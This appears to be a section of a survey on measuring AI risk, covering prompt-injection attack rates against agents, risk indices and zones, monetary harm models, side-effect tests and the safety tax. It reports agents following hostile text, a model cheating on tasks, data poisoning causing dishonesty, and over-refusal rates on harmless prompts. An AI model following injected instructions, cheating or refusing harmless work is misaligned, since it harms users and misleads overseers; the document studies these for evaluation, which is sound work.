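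### Weak agents and weak attacks

An agent can also have a low attack success rate because it isn't capable enough to carry out the attack. In *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems*, Zhu and Yang (2026) tested agents built on Qwen3 models of different sizes in a simulated office with banking, email, travel and messaging tools. They measured how many ordinary tasks each agent completed when not under attack, and how many attacks succeeded. They also measured progress, the average share of the attacker's planned steps that the agent carried out in order.

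| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks completed | Progress towards the attacker's goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 10.2% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 4 billion | 30.8% | 41.8% | 46.6% |
| 14 billion | 27.7% | 18.7% | 28.8% |

The smallest agent had by far the lowest attack rate, but it also failed at about nine in ten of the ordinary tasks. Zhu and Yang attribute the low rate partly to this lack of capability. Llama 3.1 8B seemed safe on AgentHarm for much the same reason.

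A simple product shows why this matters:

Attack success rate = chance of following the hostile instruction × chance of completing it

Suppose attacks succeed 2% of the time against each of two assistants. The first follows 2% of hostile instructions and completes all of those. The second follows 40% but completes only 5% of those. If better tools let both assistants complete whatever they attempt, attacks will still succeed 2% of the time against the first, but 40% of the time against the second.

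Attack rates therefore mean little without the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes in the same environment. The 14-billion-parameter model completed slightly fewer ordinary tasks than the 4-billion-parameter model but fewer than half as many attacks, so it would probably be the better choice for the office. The smallest model would be useless there. The progress figure also helps, because an agent that often begins an attack and then gets stuck is likely to become more dangerous with its next upgrade. The smallest agent rarely took even the first step, perhaps because it ignored the hostile text or couldn't work out how to use the tools.

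Zhu and Yang trained another language model against the 4-billion agent and used it to write the attacks, so the attacks may have suited that agent better than the larger one. The table therefore doesn't show that risk peaks at medium size in general.

The strength of the attacks matters at least as much as the model. Against the same 4-billion-parameter agent, the simplest fixed attack never succeeded, the best fixed attack succeeded 21.3% of the time, and the trained attacker reached 41.8%. The source of the attacks also mattered when Dziemian and colleagues reused successful attacks on other models. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the others 44% to 81% of the time. None of those that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus, so a tester who collects attacks from weak models will overrate a strong one.

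Some low attack success rates result from how the test was run. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a rate of 3.2% in *INFUSE*, but a spending limit had cut its runs short. The study also shows that a failed attack can do damage. With hostile text present, GPT-4o mini's success at its ordinary tasks fell from 77.5% to 62.6%. The firm would notice this as unpaid invoices, but a count of successful attacks would leave out much of it.

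### Training against capability

Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training recipe matter more than its capability in determining how well it resists attack. Zou and colleagues found much the same in the first competition. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capabilities but resisted attacks very differently. GPT-4.5 was far larger and more capable than GPT-4o but not correspondingly harder to attack. Consistent with this, Wang and colleagues found that the developer accounted for over half the variation in jailbreak results.

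Small models that resist attacks well are further evidence. In Owiredu-Ashley's tests, an agent built on the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5 took no harmful action, and neither did agents built on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the study used only one well-known kind of attack, which developers could easily have trained their newer models to ignore.

*Readable Before Actionable* (2026) handles the problem of incapacity better, because it compares models that did about equally well on ordinary tasks. Attacks succeeded 47.0% of the time against a Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion parameters and 27.1% of the time against a Llama model with 8 billion. The gap might come from training, or from the way the software marks off the different parts of a conversation for each model, since neither size nor ability at the task can easily explain a difference that large.

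All these comparisons are limited because nobody varied the training. "Training recipe" therefore refers to whatever capability doesn't explain, which could include filters around the model or the wording of its standing instructions. Developers rarely publish enough about their recipes for outsiders to tell. Training aimed at the problem doesn't always work, either. Meta had trained SecAlign 70B specifically to resist prompt injection, but in the second competition it was among the open models that Dziemian and colleagues describe as generally less robust.

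*TRACER* (2026) comes closer to an experiment, since the researchers trained models to resist hostile text and then measured the result. After one pass through the training data, attacks on a model with 7 billion parameters succeeded 9.4% of the time on average across four ways of presenting the text. Models with 3 billion parameters also learned to distrust outside text while remaining poor at answering questions, so a model can learn resistance without strong general ability. But the larger model did better than the best of the smaller ones, which suggests that capability helps a model benefit from this kind of training.

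The view that training matters more is probably right for a buyer choosing between developers, whose models differ far more in robustness than in capability. It is less certain for a developer choosing between sizes of its own model, because the Claude figures and *TRACER* both give some reason to prefer the larger one. A better test would train models of several sizes in the same way, attack each with a method tuned to that model, and also report each model's ordinary performance.

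Resistance can also improve quickly from one model to the next. When Dziemian and colleagues tried their collected attacks on Gemini 3 Pro, which hadn't been in the competition, 16% succeeded, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of the attacks had been developed against the older model, which may explain part of the gap. Gray Swan keeps repeating the competition, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the developer Reflection. A profile that quotes a rate from one of these rounds should give the round's date, because attackers find new methods after a model's release.

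## Combining capability and safety scores into a risk rating

A firm choosing a model for its office assistant might have ability profiles, guessing rates and attack success rates for several models but still has to pick one. To help, evaluators have tried combining such results into an index, sorting systems into zones that call for different precautions, and estimating expected harm in money.

### Concordia AI's risk index

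Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that works on AI safety, launched its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform in late 2025. The platform tracks models from 15 leading developers in four domains: cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. It combines a model's capability score and safety score into a Risk Index, which is higher for models that are more capable and less safe. The scores come from existing benchmarks such as these:

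| Benchmark | What it tests | Result in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Cyber | Knowledge useful for cyberattacks | Top score rose from 68.9 to 88.0 in a year |
| CyberSecEval 2 | Exploiting flaws in software | Top score rose from 55.4 to 91.7 |
| CyBench | Hacking challenges | Top score rose from 25 to 40 |
| BioLP-Bench | Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Four models beat human experts |
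| SOSBench-Bio | Refusing harmful biology requests | 15% of models refused over 80% of requests, and 35% refused under 20% |
| SOSBench-Chem | Refusing harmful chemistry requests | 30% of models refused over 80%, and 25% refused under 40% |
| StrongReject | Resisting 31 jailbreak methods | 40% of models scored above 80, and 20% below 60 |
| MASK | Honesty under pressure | Four models scored above 80, and 30% scored below 50 |

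Over the year, the record index rose by 31% in cyber offence, 38% in biology, 17% in chemistry and 50% in loss of control. The record tracks the riskiest model so far, not the typical one, so it can't fall. Indices for the GPT and Claude families stayed low in all four domains. Those for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models rose and then fell in the three misuse domains, while Grok's rose sharply in loss of control.

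Reasoning models were far more capable than the other models but about equally safe. They also made up most of what Concordia calls the risk Pareto frontier, the set of models for which no other model is both more capable and less safe. Unlike a usual Pareto frontier, it contains the worst combinations of capability and safety instead of the best.

By May 2026, safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated, according to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*. In August, Concordia AI reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. It had launched version 2.0 of the platform a few weeks earlier, so this rise may not be on the same scale as the 2025 percentages.

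An index also has no natural unit. A 50% rise in the loss-of-control index doesn't mean loss of control has become 50% more likely or would do 50% more damage. The lowest score means only that the other models scored worse, so the model with that score may still be unsafe.

Some indices rate companies instead of systems. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The reviewers worked largely from public documents and a survey that four of the companies didn't answer. A company's grade may help buyers decide how far to trust its promises, but they can't use it to compare two models from the same company.

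### How the rule of combination decides the ranking

The following example is an illustration with invented scores. Model X has a capability of 80 and a safety score of 90, both out of 100. Model Y has a capability of 50 and a safety score of 40. A simple index multiplies capability by the safety shortfall:

Risk = capability × (1 − safety ÷ 100)

X gets 80 × 0.1 = 8 and Y gets 50 × 0.6 = 30, so Y looks almost four times as risky. But if someone can remove the safeguards, the safety scores no longer matter and X is the riskier model, with a rating of 80 against Y's 50.

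| Rule | Model X | Model Y | Riskier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability × safety shortfall | 8 | 30 | Y |
| Average of capability and safety shortfall | 45 | 55 | Y |
| Capability × shortfall, after the safety scores fall by half | 44 | 40 | X |
| Capability alone | 80 | 50 | X |

The ranking changes when the models keep about 58% of their safety scores. An evaluator who expects attackers to leave less than that should rank X as riskier, and one who expects the safeguards to hold should rank Y as riskier.

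The case for ranking by capability is strong for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. As CFG's *Beyond the binary* points out, people can retrain such a model to bypass its safeguards, and the developer can't take it back. Concordia found that open-weight models were generally about as safe as proprietary ones, except in biology, where they scored notably lower. But those scores describe the models before anyone has modified them.

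The developer of a proprietary model keeps control of its safeguards and can offer the same model with different ones. The Signal (2026), a newsletter, reports that Anthropic did this in September with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. They are the same model, but only verified researchers in cybersecurity and the life sciences can use Mythos, the unrestricted version. A rating based on capability alone is the same for both versions, while the product rule rates Mythos as riskier. Neither rule accounts for the vetting of users, which may be the most important safeguard Mythos has.

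An attacker can also overcome safeguards by trying repeatedly. Suppose the safety score is the percentage of harmful requests that a model refuses, and each attempt is independent. X refuses 90% of them, but an attacker who tries 20 times has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. The same attacker is almost certain to succeed against Y. Multiplying these probabilities by capability now gives 70 for X and 50 for Y. X is the riskier model from the tenth attempt onwards, even with its safeguards intact.

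Multiplication also assumes that a model with half the capability does half the harm. But if a harmful task requires a capability of 70, Y can't do it even if it tries, so its risk on that task is zero. An index for forging supplier letters, which almost any current model can do, would need a different rule from an index for designing a virus.

One solution is to assess capability and safeguards separately. *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, distinguishes thresholds for what a model could enable without extra safeguards from thresholds for whether it is acceptable with them. Under this scheme, X would need strong safeguards because of its capability, and its developer would then have to show that they work.

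Another option is to leave the results uncombined. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists each result separately for 78 models. In November 2026, it showed that a single jailbreak attempt broke Gemini 4 Neon's safeguards 5.7% of the time for chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological weapons, and that Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs of ordinary tasks. The firm with the office assistant might care a great deal about the cheating and hardly at all about the chemical weapons result, since nobody would ask its assistant for help making one. A regulator might have the opposite priorities, and a single index could not reflect both.

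### When the scores measure the same thing

The product rule treats capability and safety as separate. But scores on about half of the safety benchmarks examined in the 2024 safetywashing study were closely correlated with general capability, so an index that uses one of these benchmarks can show an improvement in safety when only capability has improved.

In the extreme case, the safety benchmark measures only capability, so each model's safety score equals its capability score. A model scoring 50 then has an index of 50 × 0.5 = 25, one scoring 80 has 16, and one scoring 95 has about 5. Above 50, every gain in capability would lower the index, even if the developer had done no work on safety. A knowledge test such as BBQ's clear questions could have a milder version of this effect. A benchmark on which stronger models tend to score worse would raise the index faster than capability alone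 would.

Scores within a domain can overlap as well. If an index averages three tests of hacking knowledge and one test of actual attacks, knowledge gets three-quarters of the weight, even though the three tests may provide little more information than one. An evaluator can check for this by removing one benchmark at a time and seeing whether the ranking changes. If it does, the evaluator should report a range of ranks instead of a single rank.

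### The Shanghai zones

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2025) assigns a zone to each kind of risk, based on a framework that the laboratory, a Chinese research institute, had written with Concordia AI. For each risk, an evaluator considers the deployment environment, the threat source and the enabling capability, and works out how they could combine to cause harm.

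For the office assistant, the environment would include the inbox and the bank account. The threat source could be a fraudster outside the firm, a dishonest employee, or the assistant itself if it had acquired the wrong goal. The enabling capability would be whatever the plan required, such as imitating the finance director's style. An assistant with that capability but no access to email couldn't send the forged message itself, yet an index of capability and refusals would give it the same rating as an otherwise identical assistant with access.

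The analysis produces two kinds of limit. A red line is an outcome that nobody should accept, and a yellow line is a specific threat scenario that could lead to it. These limits determine the zones:

- Green: the developer can deploy the model routinely and keep monitoring it.
- Yellow: the developer needs stronger safeguards and should control deployment.
- Red: the developer should suspend development, deployment or both until it has reduced the risk adequately.

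Each area has its own zone, so a good result on self-replication can't cancel a bad one on biological weapons. The disadvantage is that two models that are far apart may both be placed in the yellow zone, and two that are almost identical may be placed in different zones because they fall just either side of the yellow line.

The first version, from July 2025, covered 18 models in seven areas, and no model crossed a red line. All were green for cyber offence and for uncontrolled AI research. Most were also green for self-replication and for deception, though some reasoning models were yellow. Most models were yellow for persuasion.

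For biological and chemical risks, Shanghai AI Laboratory couldn't rule out that most models were in the yellow zone and said that it needed more detailed threat modelling. This is a sensible way to report weak evidence, because a green rating would have implied evidence that the risk was manageable. The laboratory gave no zone for collusion between agents because it considered a model's capability alone insufficient to assess that risk.

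Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, published version 1.5 in February. They selected 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and updated five areas. The new summary table describes the experiments but has no column for zones, so it can't be used to see whether a newer model has moved from green to yellow. The main results were these:

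- **Cyber offence:** Models quickly solved easy and moderately difficult hacking challenges but consistently failed those that needed long plans or complex reverse engineering. They rarely recovered from an error.
- **Persuasion:** Reasoning models were much more persuasive than earlier models. A training method reduced how far models changed their opinions under persuasion by up to 62%, without reducing general capability.
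- **Deception:** Making 1% to 5% of the training data faulty was enough to cause dishonesty on unrelated subjects.
- **Uncontrolled AI research:** Agents picked up unsafe habits as they added to their own memories and tools, and safety reminders gave only superficial protection. Agents that interacted on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, did not seem to become less safe.

In the fifth area, self-replication, Liu and colleagues added a scenario in which an agent has limited resources and faces repeated threats of termination. They also tested an automated contest between attacking and defending models, which repaired more security flaws. The same advance in capability can strengthen both attackers and defenders, so a risk rating that counts only attacks will record the advance only as added risk.

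The cyber results were soon out of date. According to The Signal, OpenAI had declared by September 2026 that its forthcoming Astra model crossed the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety framework. A risk zone from January, when the Shanghai evaluation ended, would be a poor guide to a model released that autumn.

### Estimating the harm in money

A quantitative risk model follows the path from a capability to a particular harm and puts a number on each part of it. SaferAI, a nonprofit, has published nine such models of cyberattacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, describe risk as the expected economic damage per year, which they build up from four factors:

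Annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

They first estimate each factor for attackers who use little or no AI, drawing on records of past attacks and expert review. Then they estimate how the factors change when attackers have a model with a given score on two benchmarks, CyBench and BountyBench. Uplift is the difference between the two totals.

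Here is the arithmetic with invented numbers for one kind of invoice fraud.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 10 | 15 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 2% | 3% |
| Damage per success | £50,000 | £60,000 |
| Annual damage | £1 million | £3.24 million |

The damage more than triples even though no factor rises by more than half. The published results are similar. All four factors contributed to uplift across the nine scenarios, and none was the main cause. Neither the least nor the most skilled attackers consistently gained more from AI.

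An attack has several steps, so its chance of success is the product of the chances of success at each step. Murray and colleagues take the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods. Suppose an attack has four steps that each succeed 80% of the time and one that succeeds 5% of the time. The whole attack succeeds about 2% of the time. A model that made the four easy steps certain would raise this to 5%, while one that raised the hard step to 20% would raise it to 8%. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) names navigating a large codebase as a possible bottleneck. A general hacking score may rise a lot while the model gets no better at the bottleneck step, or hardly change when the model learns to get past it.

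No cybersecurity benchmark comes with a table for converting its scores into such probabilities, so experts have to estimate them. For one scenario, Murray and colleagues ran a Delphi study, in which nine cybersecurity experts made estimates separately, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. They also disagreed more when the benchmark tasks were harder, which is a problem because the hardest tasks are the best guide to what the next models will do.

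They also had language models act as experts, which made it practical to estimate all nine scenarios, and a human expert checked the results for implausible values. The simulated experts gave probabilities close to the human ones but predicted less total risk, particularly at high levels of AI capability, where they were also more certain. In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems available in 2025 increased the estimated risk. Models able to do every task in the two benchmarks would increase it considerably more. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions yet, and hope that publishing them will show experts where they disagree.

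They combine the uncertainties using Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for every factor from its estimated range and calculates the damage. In the invoice example, suppose each factor has a 90% chance of lying between half and twice its estimate, and the errors are lognormal, meaning an estimate is as likely to be too high by a given multiple as too low by it. If the four errors are independent, the 90% range for annual damage is about £0.8 million to £13 million.

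The errors probably aren't independent. An expert who overestimates how much AI helps attackers in one way is likely to overestimate it in others. If all four errors moved together, the range would be from £0.2 million to £52 million. The expected damage would also rise, from about £4.6 million to £13.4 million, because the very large losses pull up the average. A modeller who wrongly assumed independence would therefore underestimate both the expected damage and the uncertainty around it. Murray and colleagues partly avoid this by simulating each expert's set of estimates separately before pooling the results, so that if an expert is pessimistic about everything, the simulation reflects that.

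Unprecedented harms have no past cases from which to estimate a baseline. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, notes that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes doing the same for the most severe AI risks. Nuclear regulators also use expert estimates for accidents that have rarely or never happened. These examples show that such estimates can be useful to institutions, but not that estimates for AI would be accurate.

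Forecasters can also estimate the final outcome directly, without modelling the steps that lead to it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives expert estimates of a 0.3% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 and 2% by 2050. It contrasts these with Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance of human extinction within a few decades. The gap is larger than it looks, because extinction is only one kind of catastrophe.

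The Forecasting Research Institute now has a group of language models make forecasts every week. According to its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), the models also estimate how the risk would change if AI capabilities advanced faster or slower than expected, which comes close to estimating how much capability contributes to risk. But the simulated experts in the cyber study gave lower estimates than the human experts, so it would be unwise to treat the models' agreement with each other as confirmation that their forecasts are right.

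### Exposure and real incidents

No one seems to have published a test of whether systems with worse ratings go on to cause more harm. Rao and colleagues compared categories of risk with real incidents, but they did not test whether a model with an index of 30 causes more incidents than one with an index of 8.

Some of the data needed to test whether a risk rating predicts incidents already exists. An OECD monitor that collects news reports listed about 19,565 AI incidents and hazards in early December 2026. The entries vary widely. No index of hacking ability or refusals could be expected to predict one of the latest, a Dutch company's lawsuit over the use of its product database to train ChatGPT.

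Even a complete list of incidents would not be enough to compare the risk of two models without exposure data. Suppose model P appears in 50 incidents and model Q in 5. If P has 500 million users and Q has 5 million, P has 0.1 incidents per million users and Q has 1, so Q's rate is ten times as high. The number of users is still a rough measure of exposure, because an agent that makes payments all day creates more opportunities for harm than a chatbot that someone opens once a week. A better denominator would be the number of payments, or hours with access to a given tool. Developers and the firms that deploy their models hold most of these figures.

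Ratings can also change the outcomes evaluators use to check them. If a developer restricts a model because of its high rating, and the model then causes no incidents, the rating may have been wrong or the restriction may have worked. A fair test would compare models with different ratings but similar users and restrictions. Such models are hard to find because developers usually restrict the ones they consider most dangerous.

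*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, would have federal agencies define common hazard levels for AI, modelled on those for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months. They could probably do this for cyberattacks, which are frequent. For weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, they would have few or no incidents and would have to rely on near misses, experiments and the early steps of an attack.

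Quantitative models are easier to check in this way because they make predictions about each step. The invoice model predicts 1,800 attempts and 54 successes a year. If firms recorded about 1,800 attempts but 200 successes, the estimated chance of success would be too low, and the modeller could look for the step that had become easier. An index of 30 doesn't predict attempts, successes or pounds lost, so it is hard to say what evidence would show that it should have been 60.

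## What safety costs in performance

A developer can usually make a system safer by having it do less, like the office assistant in the earlier example that asked before every payment. To find out how much performance the system loses, someone has to measure safety and performance on the same system. This is easiest with small game-playing agents, because a program can count every change they make.

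### Side effects in SafeLife

A side effect is a change to the environment that the task did not require and the designer did not want. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) presents a game for measuring side effects. The agent moves on a grid of cells that follow the rules of Conway's Game of Life. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a live cell dies unless two or three are. The agent can create or destroy cells next to it, and it earns points for building patterns on marked squares and then leaving through an exit.

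The board also contains green patterns that do not affect the agent's reward. They are fragile, and one extra cell beside a stable pattern can destroy it. The game therefore tests whether an agent leaves these patterns alone when it has no incentive to.

To score the damage, a program runs the board for another 1,000 steps after the agent has finished. It also runs a copy in which the agent never acted, for the same total time, and compares how often each square held a green cell:

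Side-effect score = distance between the two boards ÷ green cells on the untouched board

The distance is the least work needed to turn one arrangement into the other. Destroying or adding a cell counts as 1 unit of work, and moving a cell by *d* squares counts as tanh(*d*/5), which is 0.20 for one square and 0.76 for five. Suppose a board has seven green cells in stable patterns, and the agent creates a cell beside one pattern, which kills that pattern's four cells. The score is 4/7, or about 0.57. An untouched board scores 0 and complete destruction scores 1. An agent that makes the green cells multiply can score above 1, although some people would consider that less harmful than killing them all.

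### More training without fewer side effects

In *Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators* (2021), Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh used SafeLife to test whether agents become safer as they become more capable. They trained agents for 5, 10 or 30 million steps with each of two standard reinforcement learning algorithms. DQN (deep Q-networks) learns to estimate the value of each action, while PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the agent's behaviour directly in small steps. For comparison, another agent chose its actions at random. Every agent played 1,000 episodes at each of 13 difficulty settings.

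| Agent | Levels passed | Share of maximum reward | Side-effect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 9.7% | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| DQN, 5 million steps | 4.3% | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| DQN, 10 million | 9.8% | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| DQN, 30 million | 29.9% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| PPO, 5 million | 68.2% | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| PPO, 10 million | 67.8% | 0.68 | 0.24 |
| PPO, 30 million | 70.9% | 0.70 | 0.24 |

Extra training nearly doubled DQN's reward but left its side effects about the same. PPO's side effects fell by a quarter between 5 and 10 million steps and then stopped falling. Across the six trained agents, the rank correlation between reward and side effects is only 0.09. There were enough test episodes to rule out luck in testing as the cause of PPO's improvement, but another training run might have turned out differently.

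The agent with the lowest side effects, DQN after 5 million steps, passed fewer levels than the random agent. It also explored less of the board than any other agent, so its side effects were probably low because it did very little.

Burden and colleagues found a stronger pattern when they grouped PPO's episodes by reward instead of averaging across them. Side effects rose as reward went from zero to about 0.4 of the maximum, then fell more slowly as reward approached the maximum. This rise and fall was more pronounced for the better agents. They suggest that an agent does the most damage when it has only partly learned what to do. An agent that has learned the solution goes straight to it, while one that has learned very little may get stuck in a loop and disturb nothing.

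Differences between the levels could explain part of the hump. The easiest setting uses a small board that may have no green cells at all, so high reward and low damage can occur together whatever the agent's skill. Comparing episodes within each setting would show how much of the hump remains. If it remains, the office assistant's owner should worry most about jobs the assistant half understands, such as a reconciliation it starts, gets wrong and leaves in the ledger.

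### Falling back when confidence is low

The 2021 study suggested using an agent's confidence to decide when it should be more careful. *How Sure to Be Safe?* (2022), by the same three researchers, tested this in SafeLife and Vase World, another test of side effects. The researchers added one of two confidence measures to existing agents, and a safe policy took over whenever confidence fell below a threshold. This extended the Pareto frontier, so an owner could choose previously unavailable combinations of performance and safety.

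In an invented example, a cleaning robot enters 100 rooms and follows a safe policy of stopping and touching nothing whenever its confidence is below a threshold. Without that policy, it would clean 48 of the 50 rooms where its confidence is 0.9 and break 1 vase. It would clean 20 of the 30 rooms where its confidence is 0.6 and break 6 vases. In the last 20 rooms, where its confidence is 0.3, it would clean 5 and break 10 vases.

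| The robot stops if its confidence is below | Rooms cleaned | Vases broken |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (never stops) | 73 | 17 |
| 0.5 | 68 | 7 |
| 0.8 | 48 | 1 |
| 1 (always stops) | 0 | 0 |

Each row is a point on the frontier. Raising the threshold to 0.5 saves ten vases but leaves five more rooms uncleaned, while raising it from 0.8 to 1 saves one vase and leaves 48 more uncleaned. The gain comes from the information in the confidence measure, because a robot that stopped in a random 7% of rooms would also clean about 68 but would break about 16 vases instead of 7.

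The method needs a safe fallback. Stopping is safe near vases, but Wainwright and Eckersley point out that when driving a car, the least disruptive action might seem to be letting go of the wheel.

Later methods set the amount of caution more precisely. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters* (2025) uses a statistical procedure to choose the level of uncertainty that a robot should treat as dangerous. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (Borquez and Fisac, 2026) varies caution continuously. It tests a simulated racing car with a safety filter, software that overrides the driving program when a crash looks likely. Over 60 laps with normal grip, the car never crashed with any version of the filter, and it averaged 30.4 seconds per lap with a permissive filter and 31.4 with a cautious one. On a slippery track, it crashed in 10 laps with the permissive filter and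 in none with the cautious one. A third filter, which became more cautious when the driving program was less confident, had no crashes on either surface and the fastest average laps, at 30.2 seconds with normal grip and 30.8 on the slippery track.

That result depended on a coincidence. The confidence measure fell at sharp corners because the driving program had trained on gentle ones, and sharp corners happened to be where grip mattered. The measure couldn't detect the loss of grip itself, so the filter might have stayed permissive on a familiar bend covered in ice.

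For language models, the equivalent of stopping is declining to answer. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) uses questions with known answers to find a confidence threshold that, with high probability, keeps the error rate among accepted answers below a chosen limit. For example, if the threshold is fixed in advance and 299 accepted answers contain no mistakes, the error rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. The guarantee holds only if new questions resemble the test questions. Models are sometimes confidently wrong, but if the questions are similar, a poor confidence measure mainly reduces performance, because the threshold has to rise until the model declines most questions.

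### Attainable utility preservation

Another approach is to penalise side effects during training. Wainwright and Eckersley tried the simplest version, which takes points away for every cell that differs from its starting state. With large penalties, their agents did nothing. On boards where some cells change by themselves, the penalty also gave agents a reason to stop those changes.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, instead penalised changes in what the agent could still achieve. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a second goal unrelated to its task. With one such goal, the reward for taking action *a* in state *s* is

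R(s, a) − λ × |Q(s, a) − Q(s, do nothing)|

Here R is the ordinary reward, Q is how well the agent could pursue the second goal afterwards, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the office assistant deleted the supplier records, its ability to do almost any other job would change, so the penalty would be large. Sending a routine reminder would hardly change that ability, so the penalty would be small. The designer doesn't have to list what is worth protecting.

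In SafeLife, the second goal came from a small network trained to summarise the board as a single number. With the standard settings, the method earned 98% of ordinary PPO's reward and caused just over half as many side effects. The results varied by task. On boards with randomly growing cells, the agent earned 11% more reward than PPO and caused 39% as many side effects. On boards crowded with green patterns, it earned less reward than PPO and still caused 63% as many side effects. Very large values of λ made the agent stop moving.

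All these SafeLife results are now dated, and they come from small networks that learned one game. Turner and colleagues mostly tested their networks on the same few boards they had trained them on. Partnership on AI's *Introducing the SafeLife Leaderboard* later invited other researchers to compete on the game. Work on overcautious agents continues, and in 2026 Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues proposed in *Safe But Not Sorry* that an agent's caution be adjusted during training according to how uncertain its estimates of danger are. But the largest practical losses in performance now arise when developers train language models to refuse harmful requests.

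### The safety tax on reasoning models

Aligned models may be weaker than unaligned ones, an effect known as the "alignment tax". *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces the study of it back to a paper from 2021. A more recent term is "safety tax", which Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define as

Safety tax = max(0, reasoning performance before safety training − performance after)

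Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured the performance lost to safety training in s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model. They trained the model further on 1,000 harmful questions with refusals, using two different datasets. In DirectRefusal, a short fixed thought comes before a flat refusal, while in SafeChain the model reasons at length before it refuses. The table gives average accuracy on three tests of mathematics and science, and the share of 1,000 harmful questions that got a harmful answer.

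| Stage of training | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After SafeChain as well | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After DirectRefusal instead | 32.5% | 0.8% |

SafeChain lowered accuracy by 7 percentage points and halved the harmful answers. DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers but lowered accuracy by 31 points, which left the model less accurate on these tests than before it was trained to reason. SafeChain's effects differed in other models. A DeepSeek model lost only 1 point on graduate-level science questions, while its harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. The LIMO model lost 8 points, and its harmful answers rose slightly.

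Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. Their evidence doesn't fully support this, because training on DirectRefusal also teaches a model to think briefly, which would probably make it worse at mathematics even if every example were harmless. Training a control model on short harmless answers would separate the effect of brief thinking from the effect of safety training. The harmful answers also vary in seriousness, since one of the questions Huang and colleagues count as harmful asks for a Spanish swear word.

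*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that earlier remedies reduced the tax but left a slight loss. Sun and colleagues, writing in November 2026, train safety and reasoning together. Each training step moves the model's parameters in a direction that improves some score. If the direction for safety would make reasoning worse, their method removes the conflicting part:

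New safety direction = g − min(0, g · r) ÷ |r|² × r

Here g is the direction that improves safety and r is the direction that improves reasoning. In a model with just two parameters, r might be (1, 0) and g might be (−1, 2). Their dot product is −1, so the two directions conflict, and removing the part of g that opposes r leaves (0, 2). The model keeps the safety improvement from changing the second parameter but loses the improvement from changing the first, which would have made reasoning worse.

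In tests by Sun and colleagues, a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters rose from 44.0 to 92.8 on the average of their safety measures, while its average on general tests fell from 65.5 to 64.8. One with 1.5 billion parameters improved on both. Their claim that the method effectively eliminates the tax is somewhat too strong, because the 7-billion model's score on one coding test fell from 39.8 to 33.7, and DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, lost 1.3 points on a test of general knowledge. Their proof guarantees only that the safety updates do no first-order harm to performance on the reasoning data used in training. The losses are still much smaller than those of 2025.

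### Harmless requests refused

Safety training can also cause over-refusal, in which a model turns down harmless requests. Sun and colleagues measured this on prompts that look dangerous but aren't. The table shows their results for the original 7-billion-parameter model and for several kinds of safety training.

| Safety training | Harmless prompts refused | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 51.7 |
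| SafeChain | 2.0% | 59.3 |
| STAR-1 | 35.0% | 94.3 |
| SAVeR², no harmless examples | 47.7% | 99.0 |
| SAVeR², with harmless examples | 22.3% | 96.1 |

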